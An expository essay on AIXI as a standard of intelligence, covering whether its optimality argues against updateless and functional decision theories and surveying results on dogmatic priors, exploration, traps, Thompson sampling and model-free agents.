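# AIXI as a Standard of Intelligence and the Need for Exotic Decision Theories

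## AIXI, the rival decision theories and the argument at issue

AIXI is a mathematical model of a general-purpose learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining Ray Solomonoff's theory of how to predict a sequence from an unknown source with the theory of sequential decisions founded by John von Neumann and Richard Bellman. The agent assumes only that some computer program could generate its environment, and at each step it takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, because its definition contains a sum over infinitely many programs. Researchers still study it as an ideal, and Hutter has called it a gold standard for practical systems.

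Over the same years, decision theory, the study of rational choice, has produced proposals that look unlike AIXI's rule. The best known are updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). Under both, an agent considers things that depend on its choice but are not caused by it, such as the behaviour of an exact copy of itself or a forecast somebody made yesterday. AIXI's rule has no term for such things. If AIXI is nevertheless the ideal agent, an ideal agent would seem to have no use for them, and the newer theories would solve a problem that a perfectly rational agent never faces. Whether this follows depends on what AIXI is and what people mean by calling it a standard.

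### How AIXI chooses

In cycle $k$, Hutter's agent performs an action $a_k$, and its environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. This repeats for $m$ cycles, the agent's lifetime. For a chess player, the observation would be the position on the board, and the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. A policy is a rule that specifies the agent's action after every possible history of actions and percepts.

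The agent could calculate the best policy if it knew how its environment behaved. It does not know this, so it needs a prior, which gives each hypothesis a weight before any evidence comes in. AIXI uses a universal prior, an idea Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. If fair coin flips write the program for a universal machine $U$, an idealised computer that can run any program, then a particular program $q$ of $\ell(q)$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell(q)}$. Every computable hypothesis therefore has some weight, and each additional bit in a program halves its weight. Environments with randomness need no separate treatment, since they are mixtures of deterministic programs.

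Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The line is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum runs over every program $q$ that prints exactly the percepts $o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m$ when $U$ runs it on the actions $a_1\ldots a_m$. The weights of these programs add up to the plausibility of that series of percepts, given those actions. The square bracket holds the total reward from the present cycle to the last. Each sum over $o$ and $r$ averages over the percepts that might arrive, and each $\max$ picks the best action in reply. Sums and maxima alternate because the agent will see each percept before it acts again, much as a chess program alternates between its own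 moves and its opponent's. The $\arg\max$ at the far left returns the best action rather than its value.

Two features of the formula matter for what follows. First, it fixes past actions and percepts at their actual values, so any program that would have produced different percepts in response to those actions drops out of the sum. This is how AIXI learns, and it is ordinary Bayesian updating. Second, in the expression $U(q, a_1\ldots a_m)$, a program receives the agent's actions as inputs, but not the policy behind them. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) make a related condition explicit: an environment must be "chronological", meaning that the percepts up to a given time do not depend on later actions.

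For example, suppose that only two programs exist, one 3 bits long and the other 5 bits long, and that the agent can go left or right.

| Environment | Weight | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-bit program | 1/8 | 6 | 5 |
| 5-bit program | 1/32 | 0 | 10 |

The weights add up to 5/32, and dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The equation omits this division, which changes every action's score by the same factor and so doesn't affect which action scores highest. If the agent acts for only one cycle, the expected reward is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.8 for going left and 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 for going right. The agent goes right, even though the more likely environment gives a higher reward for going left.

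If the agent instead has two cycles, its first action reveals which program is running, because the two programs give different rewards for each action. It can then take the better action in the second cycle. Going right first yields 5 + 6 = 11 in the 3-bit environment and 10 + 10 = 20 in the 5-bit one, an expected total of 12.8. Going left first yields 12 and 10 respectively, an expected total of 11.6. So the agent goes right. If it receives a reward of 5, it switches to left, and the 5-bit program no longer affects what it does. An agent that chose a complete policy before the first cycle would also go right, then left after a 5 or right after a 10. Planning everything in advance and deciding step by step lead to the same behaviour in this example, but they differ in some other cases, and much of the argument for updateless theories rests on those cases.

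### Newcomb's problem

Stripped of its learning, AIXI's rule is an old one. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, name it after Leonard Savage and write it as follows for a single choice:

$$\arg\max_{a}\sum_{e}P_a(e)\,u(e)$$

Here $e$ is a percept, $u(e)$ is its utility, and $P_a(e)$ is the probability of that percept if the agent does $a$. The rule takes $P_a$ as given. For a dualistic agent, one that is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts, it is usually clear what $P_a$ should be. Everitt and his co-authors consider the dualistic assumption accurate for programs that play chess, Go or video games. It fails when the environment contains information about the agent that does not come through the agent's actions.

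The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it expected one-boxing. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a version in which the predictor has been right in 99% of previous cases.

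Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and the agent's choice cannot change that. If $p$ is the probability that the box contains the million dollars, the expected payoff is 1,000,000$p$ dollars for one-boxing and 1,000,000$p$ + 1,000 dollars for two-boxing. Two-boxing is worth 1,000 dollars more for every value of $p$, so the causal agent takes both boxes.

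Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that gives the highest expected utility when taken as evidence about the world. One-boxing is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw it, so its expected payoff is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars. The expected payoff of two-boxing is 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 dollars, so the agent takes one box. In Everitt and colleagues' formulation, EDT and CDT both average over the hidden state $s$, here the contents of the opaque box, and differ only in how they weight each state. CDT uses $P(s)$, while EDT uses $P(s \mid a)$, where $a$ is the act. When the act carries no information about the hidden state, these weights are equal and the theories agree.

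Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or predicted, including in the predictor's forecast. If the output is "one box", the predictor very probably forecast that and put the million in the box. The FDT agent therefore takes one box, with the same expected payoffs of $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both.

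Wei Dai introduced UDT in 2009. Its agent follows the policy that looked best under its prior, even after learning which case it is in. Before the predictor makes its forecast, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so the updateless agent one-boxes too.

Whether any of these one-boxers is rational remains in dispute. Everitt and his co-authors cite a 2009 survey of philosophers in which 31.4% of 931 responses favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing. Defenders of one-boxing point out that agents who one-box nearly always leave as millionaires. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal, accepts this but denies that it settles the question. The review holds that when both boxes are transparent, taking both is rational because it guarantees 1,000 dollars more, even though most agents who choose rationally end up poorer.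 On this view, the two sides disagree about whether to judge a choice by how well the agents who make it generally fare or by what it adds to the situation they are in. If the review is right, ideal agents don't need FDT, and the argument for this doesn't depend on AIXI.

### Two departures under one name

Newcomb's problem separates CDT from the other three theories but does not separate those three from each other. This has encouraged people to treat "exotic" decision theory as a single idea, although it contains at least two. One is acausal reasoning, which takes non-causal dependence into account. The other is refusing to update, which means judging policies by the prior instead of judging acts by what one has since observed. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, also treat these as distinct insights, which they call "logical counterfactuals" and "policy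 selection".

The twin prisoner's dilemma isolates non-causal dependence. Two identical deterministic agents must each cooperate or defect, with no communication. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, mutual cooperation gives each a utility of 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. A causal agent that assigns probability $p$ to its twin's cooperating computes an expected utility of $2p$ for cooperation and $2p + 1$ for defection, so it defects. But the twins run the same program on the same inputs, so they cannot choose differently. An agent that takes this into account compares 2 with 1 and cooperates. Updating plays no part, because neither twin has observed anything that bears on the choice.

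Transparent Newcomb isolates the effect of updating on what the agent sees. Both boxes are open to view, and the predictor has put the million in the second box if and only if it expected the agent to one-box upon seeing it full. An evidential agent that sees the million learns nothing more about the box from its own choice, so it takes both boxes, as the causal agent does. Yet both would have preferred to be a different kind of agent. MacDermott and colleagues put the expected winnings of such two-boxers at 11,000 dollars. An agent with a binding commitment to leave the thousand whenever it sees the million, and to take it otherwise, can expect 990,010 dollars. An updateless agent follows that policy without having made any commitment. Unlike in the two-cycle example above, the percept itself, a full box or an empty one, depends on what the agent would do. The environment is therefore policy-dependent,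 and planning in advance no longer matches deciding step by step.

MacDermott and his co-authors turn the distinction into a grid. An agent can count evidential, causal or logical dependence, and it can update or not, which makes six theories:

| Theory | Dependence counted | Updates? | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | causal | yes | two-box | two-box | defect |
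| EDT | evidential | yes | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| Updateful FDT | logical | yes | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | causal | no | one-box | one-box | defect |
| Updateless EDT | evidential | no | one-box | one-box | cooperate |
| FDT | logical | no | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

Updateless CDT one-boxes in both versions of Newcomb's problem, although it considers only ordinary causal effects. It chooses a policy, which, unlike the act, already existed for the predictor to examine, so the forecast is one of the policy's effects. One-boxing therefore does not prove that an agent reasons acausally. Only the twin case reveals acausal reasoning, because the twin's policy is not a physical effect of the agent's own.

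UDT does not fit neatly into any one row. Dai intended it as an evidential theory that treats the agent as an algorithm instead of a particular body. MacDermott and his co-authors would rather group its notion of dependence with FDT's, but they concede that neither theory has a formal definition precise enough for a firm comparison. They see a harder problem for FDT in that nobody has explained how an agent could learn what would follow if the output of its own program, which is a mathematical fact, were different. A causal agent, by contrast, can in principle learn the effects of its acts from randomised experiments. They think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since it needs only observed correlations and differs from FDT mainly on problems whose coherence philosophers doubt.

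AIXI updates on everything it sees and treats its actions as inputs from outside. It makes neither departure, and an argument that it doesn't need one would not automatically show that it doesn't need the other. Its equation also doesn't settle whether it would take one box or both in Newcomb's problem. Everitt and colleagues note that writing the problem in Savage's form requires first deciding whether $P_a$ should come from intervening on the act or from conditioning on it. Either choice yields a well-formed rule.

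### What "gold standard" means

Those who hold AIXI up as a standard have meant at least three different things by it.

It can be an upper bound on a score. Shane Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), turned informal definitions of intelligence from many experts into one measure for arbitrary machines. In the notation of Leike and Hutter it amounts to

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}w_\nu V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

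where $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, and $w_\nu$ is the weight of that environment under the universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score. It could hardly fail to, since the score is the very quantity that AIXI maximises. The claim in Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, belongs here: he wrote of "strong arguments" that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". The word "unbiased" has since come under strain. The score depends on which universal machine assigns the program lengths, and Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory". They allow that it "may still serve as a gold standard for AI".

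The phrase "gold standard" can also mean a target to approximate. Hutter used it this way in 2009, when he called AIXI the gold standard that practical general-purpose programs "should aim at". He compared AIXI to minimax search, an exhaustive look-ahead that no chess program can complete but every classical chess program imitates. Such a target has to be useful to designers, but it need not be a complete account of rationality. Minimax, for example, is not always the best way to beat a weak opponent who makes mistakes.

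The most ambitious meaning is a full account of ideal agency, which leaves open only how to compute the rational choice. Hutter has come close to claiming this as well. In the same 2009 paper, he describes AIXI as the first complete theory of artificial intelligence, with all the conceptual problems solved and only the computational ones left, but he also concedes that a convincing notion of optimality is still missing and that "victory cannot be claimed yet".

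According to Soares and Fallenstein, a full account would have to identify the best action available to an agent, given a description of an environment and which agent within it is meant, even if nobody could run the procedure. AIXI's equation does not accept a problem in that form, because it has variables for the environment's program and for the actions but no way to mark part of the program as the agent.

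Other writers praise AIXI without going this far. Yudkowsky and Muhia, in *AIXI*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, call it "the perfect rolling sphere of advanced agent theory". The image comes from elementary physics, where students work out how an ideal sphere rolls before they turn to real objects. Ignoring friction in the ideal case does not imply that friction does not exist. Yudkowsky and Muhia likewise describe AIXI as unrealistic but indispensable for understanding more complicated cases.

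In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use AIXI as "a bit of a foil". They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, with Emmy, a robot who is part of the world she acts on. They say AIXI gives a good theoretical model of Alexei, and they would like to understand Emmy equally well. The obstacle is the $\arg\max$ over actions. Alexei has a function from button presses to outcomes and can search it for the best input. Emmy has no such function, because her choice is part of the world she is reasoning about, and that world may contain other robots running her code.

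### The argument

Hutter and others have made the claims on which the case against exotic theories draws, mostly in the course of other discussions. The following is a reconstruction of how they would fit together:

1. AIXI is an optimal agent. No other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior.
2. AIXI's rule is plain maximisation of expected reward, with actions as inputs to the environment. It has no term for copies or predictions of the agent, and it updates on its whole history.
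3. Optimality does not require anything that an optimal agent does without.
4. Therefore optimality requires neither acausal reasoning nor updatelessness.

The argument is appealing because AIXI is "universal", meaning that its prior includes every computable environment. It is natural to suppose that these include worlds with predictors and copies of the agent, and that if a special style of reasoning earned more reward in those worlds, the agent with the highest expected reward would already use it. The argument also doesn't depend on intuitions about Newcomb's problem, so it appeals to people who find such thought experiments contrived.

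For the argument to work, "optimal" must mean the same thing in the first premise and the conclusion. If it means getting the highest score on the intelligence measure, the first premise is true by construction, but the conclusion is only that an agent can get that score without exotic reasoning. The measure averages over environments that take actions as inputs, and it isn't obvious that these include worlds that respond directly to the agent's policy, as Transparent Newcomb does. A conclusion about rational agents in general requires reading the first premise as a full account of ideal agency, and Hutter does not say that anyone has established this.

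A defender of AIXI can answer that its list of environments is long enough. Programs can contain predictors that study the agent's past behaviour and act on what they find, and this may be enough to cover every case that matters. Whether it is depends partly on a mathematical question about which policy-dependent worlds can be rewritten as worlds that respond only to actions. It also depends on AIXI itself, which is uncomputable and so cannot be part of any environment on its own list. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) address this second difficulty in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, attempting to prove where AIXI fails as a model of an agent inside its world.

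Refuting the argument would not show that UDT or FDT is correct, because an ideal agent inside the world might need a better theory than AIXI's and still two-box in Newcomb's problem, as philosophers who favor two-boxing would expect. The grid of six theories also doesn't allow a single verdict on everything "exotic". Someone could accept the argument against acausal reasoning, defect against the twin, and still hold that an agent should choose its policy from the prior.

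## Proofs about AIXI's optimality and their limits

The reconstructed argument begins with the premise that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal prior. This is a theorem, and its proof takes only a few lines. Showing that the theorem makes AIXI a standard for other agents is harder, because "optimal" has several definitions in this literature and AIXI does not satisfy all of them.

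### Why AIXI has the highest intelligence score

Legg and Hutter's score $\Upsilon(\pi)$ adds up a policy's values $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ across all computable environments, with each value rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and weighted by $w_\nu$.

The same number comes out if one averages the environments first. Mixing them all with the weights $w_\nu$ gives a single environment $\xi$, in which each series of percepts has the weighted average of its probabilities in the separate environments. Expected reward is linear in these probabilities, so

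$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}w_\nu V^{\pi}_{\nu}=V^{\pi}_{\xi}$$

AIXI is by definition the policy with the highest value in $\xi$, so it has the highest score. The proof uses no other fact about AIXI, so it also works for any other set of weights and the agent that is Bayes-optimal for them, meaning the agent with the highest expected reward under those weights.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) still use this upper bound in *From AGI to ASI*, which considers how AI might develop beyond the human level. Their scale is conceptually based on the score. They use "artificial general intelligence" for a system roughly as capable as the median person, and "superintelligence" for one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. The scale ends at AIXI, which computable systems can approach but not reach. Legg and Hutter are among the paper's fourteen authors.

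Genewein and colleagues explain that the bound means AIXI earns the highest average reward under the universal prior, not the most reward in every environment. A more specialised learning algorithm may outperform it on a particular set of benchmarks, and AIXI is certain to do better only once the set of tasks is broad enough. They also acknowledge the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in the actual world.

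An agent's high score is also weak evidence of how it reasons. Leike and Hutter prove that computable policies can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. Their proof uses a policy that reads AIXI's first $k$ actions from a lookup table and then repeats one arbitrary action forever. Because of discounting, the rewards after step $k$ hardly count if $k$ is large, so this policy scores almost as well as AIXI without having beliefs or making plans. By the reasoning of the argument's third premise, near-optimality would therefore require neither learning nor planning. This is true only in the narrow sense that the score depends on nothing but the agent's actions. It would be poor advice to a designer, who would have to solve AIXI's equation to fill in the table. Similarly, AIXI's lack of acausal reasoning may not mean that a designer can do without it.

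### Pareto optimality

AIXI's score depends on how much weight each environment gets. A criterion that compares policies environment by environment would avoid this, and Hutter proposed one in 2002 in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. AIXI meets this condition because no policy has a higher weighted total. Since every environment has positive weight, a policy that did better than AIXI in one environment and no worse in the rest would have a higher total.

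Hutter also proved a stronger property, "balanced" Pareto optimality. A rival can beat AIXI in some environments, but its weighted gains there never exceed its weighted losses elsewhere. In the earlier example with a 3-bit and a 5-bit program, an agent with a single cycle to act goes right. A rival that goes left earns 1 more in the 3-bit environment and 10 less in the 5-bit one. The 3-bit environment has four times the weight, so a rival that loses 10 in the 5-bit environment can gain at most 2.5 in the 3-bit one.

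Thirteen years later, Leike and Hutter showed that plain Pareto optimality does not set AIXI apart, because every policy has it. If a rival dominated a policy $\pi$, the two would have to choose differently after some history that both can reach. An environment can reproduce this history and then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent makes $\pi$'s choice, and 0 forever otherwise. A program can generate this environment even if $\pi$ is uncomputable, because it has to store only one finite history and one action. The environment therefore belongs to the class, and the rival does worse than $\pi$ in it, so the rival cannot dominate $\pi$.

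The proof works for an agent that never moves and for one that tries to minimise its reward. It also works for any policy that UDT or FDT might recommend, so Pareto optimality is no reason to prefer AIXI to them. Restricting the class of environments does little to change this, because the environment in the proof needs only finitely many states.

### A prior that keeps AIXI from exploring

Balanced Pareto optimality does single AIXI out, since it amounts to having the highest intelligence score. But that score depends on the universal machine that determines the length of each program. The choice of machine matters little for pure prediction. Any universal machine can run another's programs with a fixed-length translation program, so changing machines alters the number of prediction errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter used what they call a "dogmatic prior" to prove that AIXI has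 no similar guarantee, though many people had hoped for one.

The construction begins with an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish. They define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. As soon as the agent departs from $\pi$, the reward drops to 0 and stays there forever, an outcome they call "hell". Since $\pi$ is computable, $\nu$ belongs to AIXI's class of environments, and a universal prior may give it a large weight. For a small number $\varepsilon$, they form the new mixture

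$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This mixture still gives every environment in the class some weight, so it is as universal as $\xi$. The weights add up to less than 1, but the definition allows this, and it does not affect the agent's choices.

Suppose the agent has followed $\pi$ so far. Then $\nu$ and $\xi$ gave the same probability to everything it has seen, so the probability of $\nu$ is still $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and that of $\xi$ is still $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, however many observations it has made. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these are about 0.99 and 0.01.

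If the agent keeps following $\pi$, its expected reward is $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$ in both $\nu$ and $\xi$, where $h$ is the history so far. If it departs from $\pi$, it gets nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. Following $\pi$ is therefore the only optimal action whenever $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent follows $\pi$ unless it expects less than one hundredth of the maximum reward from it.

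A single unpunished departure would refute $\nu$, but the agent never judges the experiment worth the risk. It therefore never gathers the evidence that would correct its prior, even though it updates and maximises expected reward without error.

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI perform very badly. In one prediction task, the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and a policy $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. With a dogmatic prior for $\pi$, AIXI will earn an average of 1/3 per bit, less than it would earn by guessing at random. If AIXI must choose among slot machines, a dogmatic prior can make it spend its whole lifetime on any machine that pays something. An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids the problem in the prediction task, because the prospect of later punishment doesn't affect its choices.

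Leike and Hutter conclude that if AIXI uses a dogmatic prior for a bad policy, its intelligence score under the original prior can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. They also conclude that any version of AIXI scores close to zero under some universal prior. One such prior puts nearly all its weight on an environment that punishes AIXI's first action forever and rewards any other first action forever. Every computable policy, even one that does nothing, gets very close to the highest possible score under some universal prior.

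The result is stronger for an agent with a finite lifetime, because every policy then has a universal prior under which AIXI would follow only that policy. There is also an "indifference prior" under which all policies are equally good. It comes from a machine that scrambles each of the agent's actions with a random bit before passing it to the environment's program, so the agent's choices don't affect its expected reward.

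### AIXI as a relative standard

Leike and Hutter conclude that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain". AIXI can still serve as a relative standard, since an agent can be optimal when measured with the same machine that defines its prior.

The dependence of AIXI's score on the choice of machine weakens the step from a top score to ideal behaviour, and so weakens the argument against exotic decision theories. Whichever machine one chooses, the AIXI built on it gets the top score by that machine's measure, and its rule never includes acausal or updateless reasoning. But if any policy can be AIXI's policy under some universal prior, AIXI's choice of an action is not a reason to favour that action until somebody has defended the prior.

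One defence of AIXI is that dogmatic machines are contrived and that a natural machine would cause no such trouble. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but they could not find an acceptable definition of "natural". In 2010, Markus Müller had tried to define it by having each machine simulate the others, with probabilities that depend on the length of the translation programs. The machines that turned up most often in the long run would count as natural, but he found that the process has no stable long-run distribution.

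Another proposal requires short translation programs, in both directions, between the chosen machine and some reference machine. As Leike and Hutter point out, this only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine. Their figures for the length of the translations also suggest that the test is too lenient. Running the reference machine's programs on the dogmatic machine takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits, or 7 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The translation in the other direction must describe the reference machine, $\varepsilon$ and the policy $\pi$, which takes few bits if $\pi$ is as simple as "do nothing". The test does rule out the indifference prior for long-lived agents, since its translation needs one bit per step of the agent's life.

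An informal argument suggests that extreme dogmatism is unlikely on a natural machine, meaning one a programmer would recognise. On such a machine, "the world carries on as usual, except that departures from $\pi$ lead to hell" takes more bits than "the world carries on as usual", so it starts with less weight. A hypothesis in which departures lead to paradise takes about as many bits as the one with hell, so the two should roughly cancel. However, this argument gives no bound on how badly AIXI might do.

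Genewein and colleagues mention the common view that the choice of machine is irrelevant in the limit, but they think it may matter in practice. They suggest training an approximation of the universal agent on as much data from interesting sources as possible. Such data could break a dogma if it includes departures from $\pi$ that went unpunished. But no finite record could rule out every dogma, because there is always a prior under which only departures after the record ends are punished.

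### Learning in the true environment

An agent's performance in its actual environment may matter more than its average performance across hypothetical environments. Researchers also ask whether an agent placed in an unknown environment $\mu$ eventually does as well as one that knew $\mu$ from the start. Hutter calls a policy "self-optimising" for a class of environments if its average reward converges to the best achievable average in every member of the class. He proved that if some policy is self-optimising for a class, the Bayes-optimal policy is too.

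To see why, let $V^*_\nu$ be the value that a fully informed agent would achieve in $\nu$, and call the shortfall from $V^*_\nu$ a policy's loss. The Bayes-optimal policy $\pi_\xi$ has the highest weighted sum of values, so it also has the lowest weighted sum of losses. If $\tilde\pi$ is a self-optimising policy, then

$$w_\mu\,(V^*_\mu-V^{\pi_\xi}_\mu)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w_\nu\,(V^*_\nu-V^{\pi_\xi}_\nu)\;\le\;\sum_\nu w_\nu\,(V^*_\nu-V^{\tilde\pi}_\nu)$$

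The first inequality holds because no loss is negative, so one term of the sum cannot exceed the whole. As the agent's lifetime grows, $\tilde\pi$'s average loss per step shrinks to zero in every environment, and so does the right-hand side. The Bayes-optimal agent's average loss in the true environment is at most $1/w_\mu$ times the right-hand side, and since $1/w_\mu$ is constant, this loss also shrinks to zero.

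Hutter applied the theorem to ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the process is ergodic if some policy visits every state again and again. An agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps can act at random for about $m^{2/3}$ of them, estimate the process, and then follow the best policy for its estimate. Its average loss shrinks in proportion to $m^{-1/3}$. By the theorem, the Bayes-optimal agent also converges to the optimum. It has no separate exploration phase, but explores because it expects the information to increase its later reward.

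For an agent that discounts future rewards, the result holds only if the agent becomes more and more far-sighted over time. Geometric discounting, the most common scheme, does not meet this condition, because each step's reward always counts for a fixed fraction less than the one before.

AIXI's own class of environments is too broad for the theorem to help. Suppose that in one environment, going left at the first step brings a reward of 1 forever and going right brings 0 forever, and that in another these rewards are reversed. Both environments are computable, but no policy can do well in both, so the class of all computable environments lacks the self-optimising policy that the theorem requires. Dogmatic priors rely on the same kind of irreversible punishment, which ergodic processes exclude, so Leike and Hutter name far-sighted agents in ergodic processes as a notable exception to their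 negative results.

In every computable environment, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value with probability one. This is not enough to act well, because a good choice also depends on the value of the actions AIXI does not take. The dogmatic agent learns exactly what it earns by following $\pi$ but remains wrong forever about the alternatives. Laurent Orseau had already proved in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, meaning that its value does not always converge to the optimal value.

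*From AGI to ASI*, which Orseau co-authored with Genewein and colleagues, states that AIXI solves the trade-off between exploring and exploiting implicitly and stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain. The two accounts are compatible, because AIXI stops when further exploration is no longer worthwhile by its own estimate, and its certainty at that point may come from the prior instead of the evidence.

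### Traps

Requiring an ideal agent to eventually succeed in every environment can conflict with good sense. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of permanently ending the interaction. If each step's reward counts half as much as the previous one, always choosing the safe action is worth 1, and always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3. An agent that does not know about the danger can discover it by taking the risky action, but the first attempt may end the interaction.

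Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, warn that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid such traps. Once the agent is caught, all its actions are equally bad, so any of them is technically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent also has to try every trap in case one hides something valuable, so a prudent agent that refuses to do this is not asymptotically optimal.

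Traps also limit what anyone can prove about regret, the total reward an agent forgoes compared with the best informed policy. Ideally, regret would grow more slowly than time, so that the average loss per step approached zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that no policy can guarantee this in general environments, because an agent can fall into a trap from which it never recovers.

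Leike and colleagues therefore restrict their regret result to "recoverable" environments. If an agent in such an environment follows the worst possible policy for a long time and then switches to the best one, the value it loses shrinks to zero over time.

### Agents that keep exploring

AIXI can fail by exploring too little, so the natural fix is to make an agent explore more. Some of this exploration has to be random. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a 2011 proof by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that, for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/4, no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, is guaranteed to eventually stay within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value in every environment.

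Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, has the agent draw one environment at random from its posterior, with more probable environments drawn more often. The agent follows the best policy for that environment long enough to cover most of the rewards it cares about, then draws again. A dogmatic prior cannot keep such an agent following $\pi$ for long. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, about one draw in a hundred is an environment other than the threatening one. If the best policy for that environment departs from $\pi$, the agent follows it and finds out whether the threat was real.

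Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap between this agent's value and the optimal value goes to zero in every environment of a countable class, such as the class of all computable ones. The agent may still make serious mistakes infinitely often, as long as they become ever rarer. In one of their examples, it can collect a steady reward or test a path that might have opened since it last looked. Even if the path never opens, the agent keeps testing it. Whenever it does, with a discount factor of 0.9, its policy is at least 0.045 short of the optimum on a scale from 0 to 1.

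They left open whether any randomising agent could avoid such relapses. In 2019, Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter showed that one could, with an agent called Inq, short for "inquisitive". Inq is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn about which environment it is in. If it looks only a bounded distance ahead, its value converges to the optimum with probability one in every computable environment.

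More exploration can make an agent worse by some measures. Leike and colleagues compare Thompson sampling with the Bayes-optimal policy on a row of slot machines. The first machine always pays $1-\varepsilon$. Exactly one of the other $n$ pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the Bayes-optimal agent always plays the first machine and forgoes $\varepsilon n$ over $n$ steps. The Thompson sampler tries about half of the others before it finds the best one, so it forgoes roughly $n/2$. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the Bayes-optimal agent forgoes 1 and the Thompson sampler about 500, so the Bayes-optimal agent earns more over those thousand steps even though it never finds the best machine.

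An agent can sometimes do well by both standards. Leike and his co-authors note that, with a suitable prior, Thompson sampling behaves like the Bayes-optimal agent most of the time. It then has a nearly maximal intelligence score and still converges to the optimum.

### AIQI

AIXI, Inq and the Thompson sampler all use explicit models of their environment. Kim and Lee present Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), an agent that doesn't. It predicts how much reward will follow each action, without predicting what the world will do in between. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but acts at random at a small fixed rate $\tau$.

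AIQI learns by extrapolating the series of its past rewards. The total reward that follows an action becomes known only after some number of steps $H$, so the most recent totals are always missing. Kim and Lee therefore enter totals into the history only at intervals of at least $H$ steps, so that every total the agent needs is available when it makes a prediction. A Bayesian mixture of many possible predictors then estimates the next total.

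They prove that, for any tolerance $\varepsilon$, one can set AIQI's parameters so that its value eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum with probability one. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, their conditions allow random actions at most once in a thousand steps and require predictions that cover the next 66 steps. AIQI is the first agent without a model of its environment proven to do this in so general a setting. It also comes within $\varepsilon$ of Bayes-optimal behaviour in the long run.

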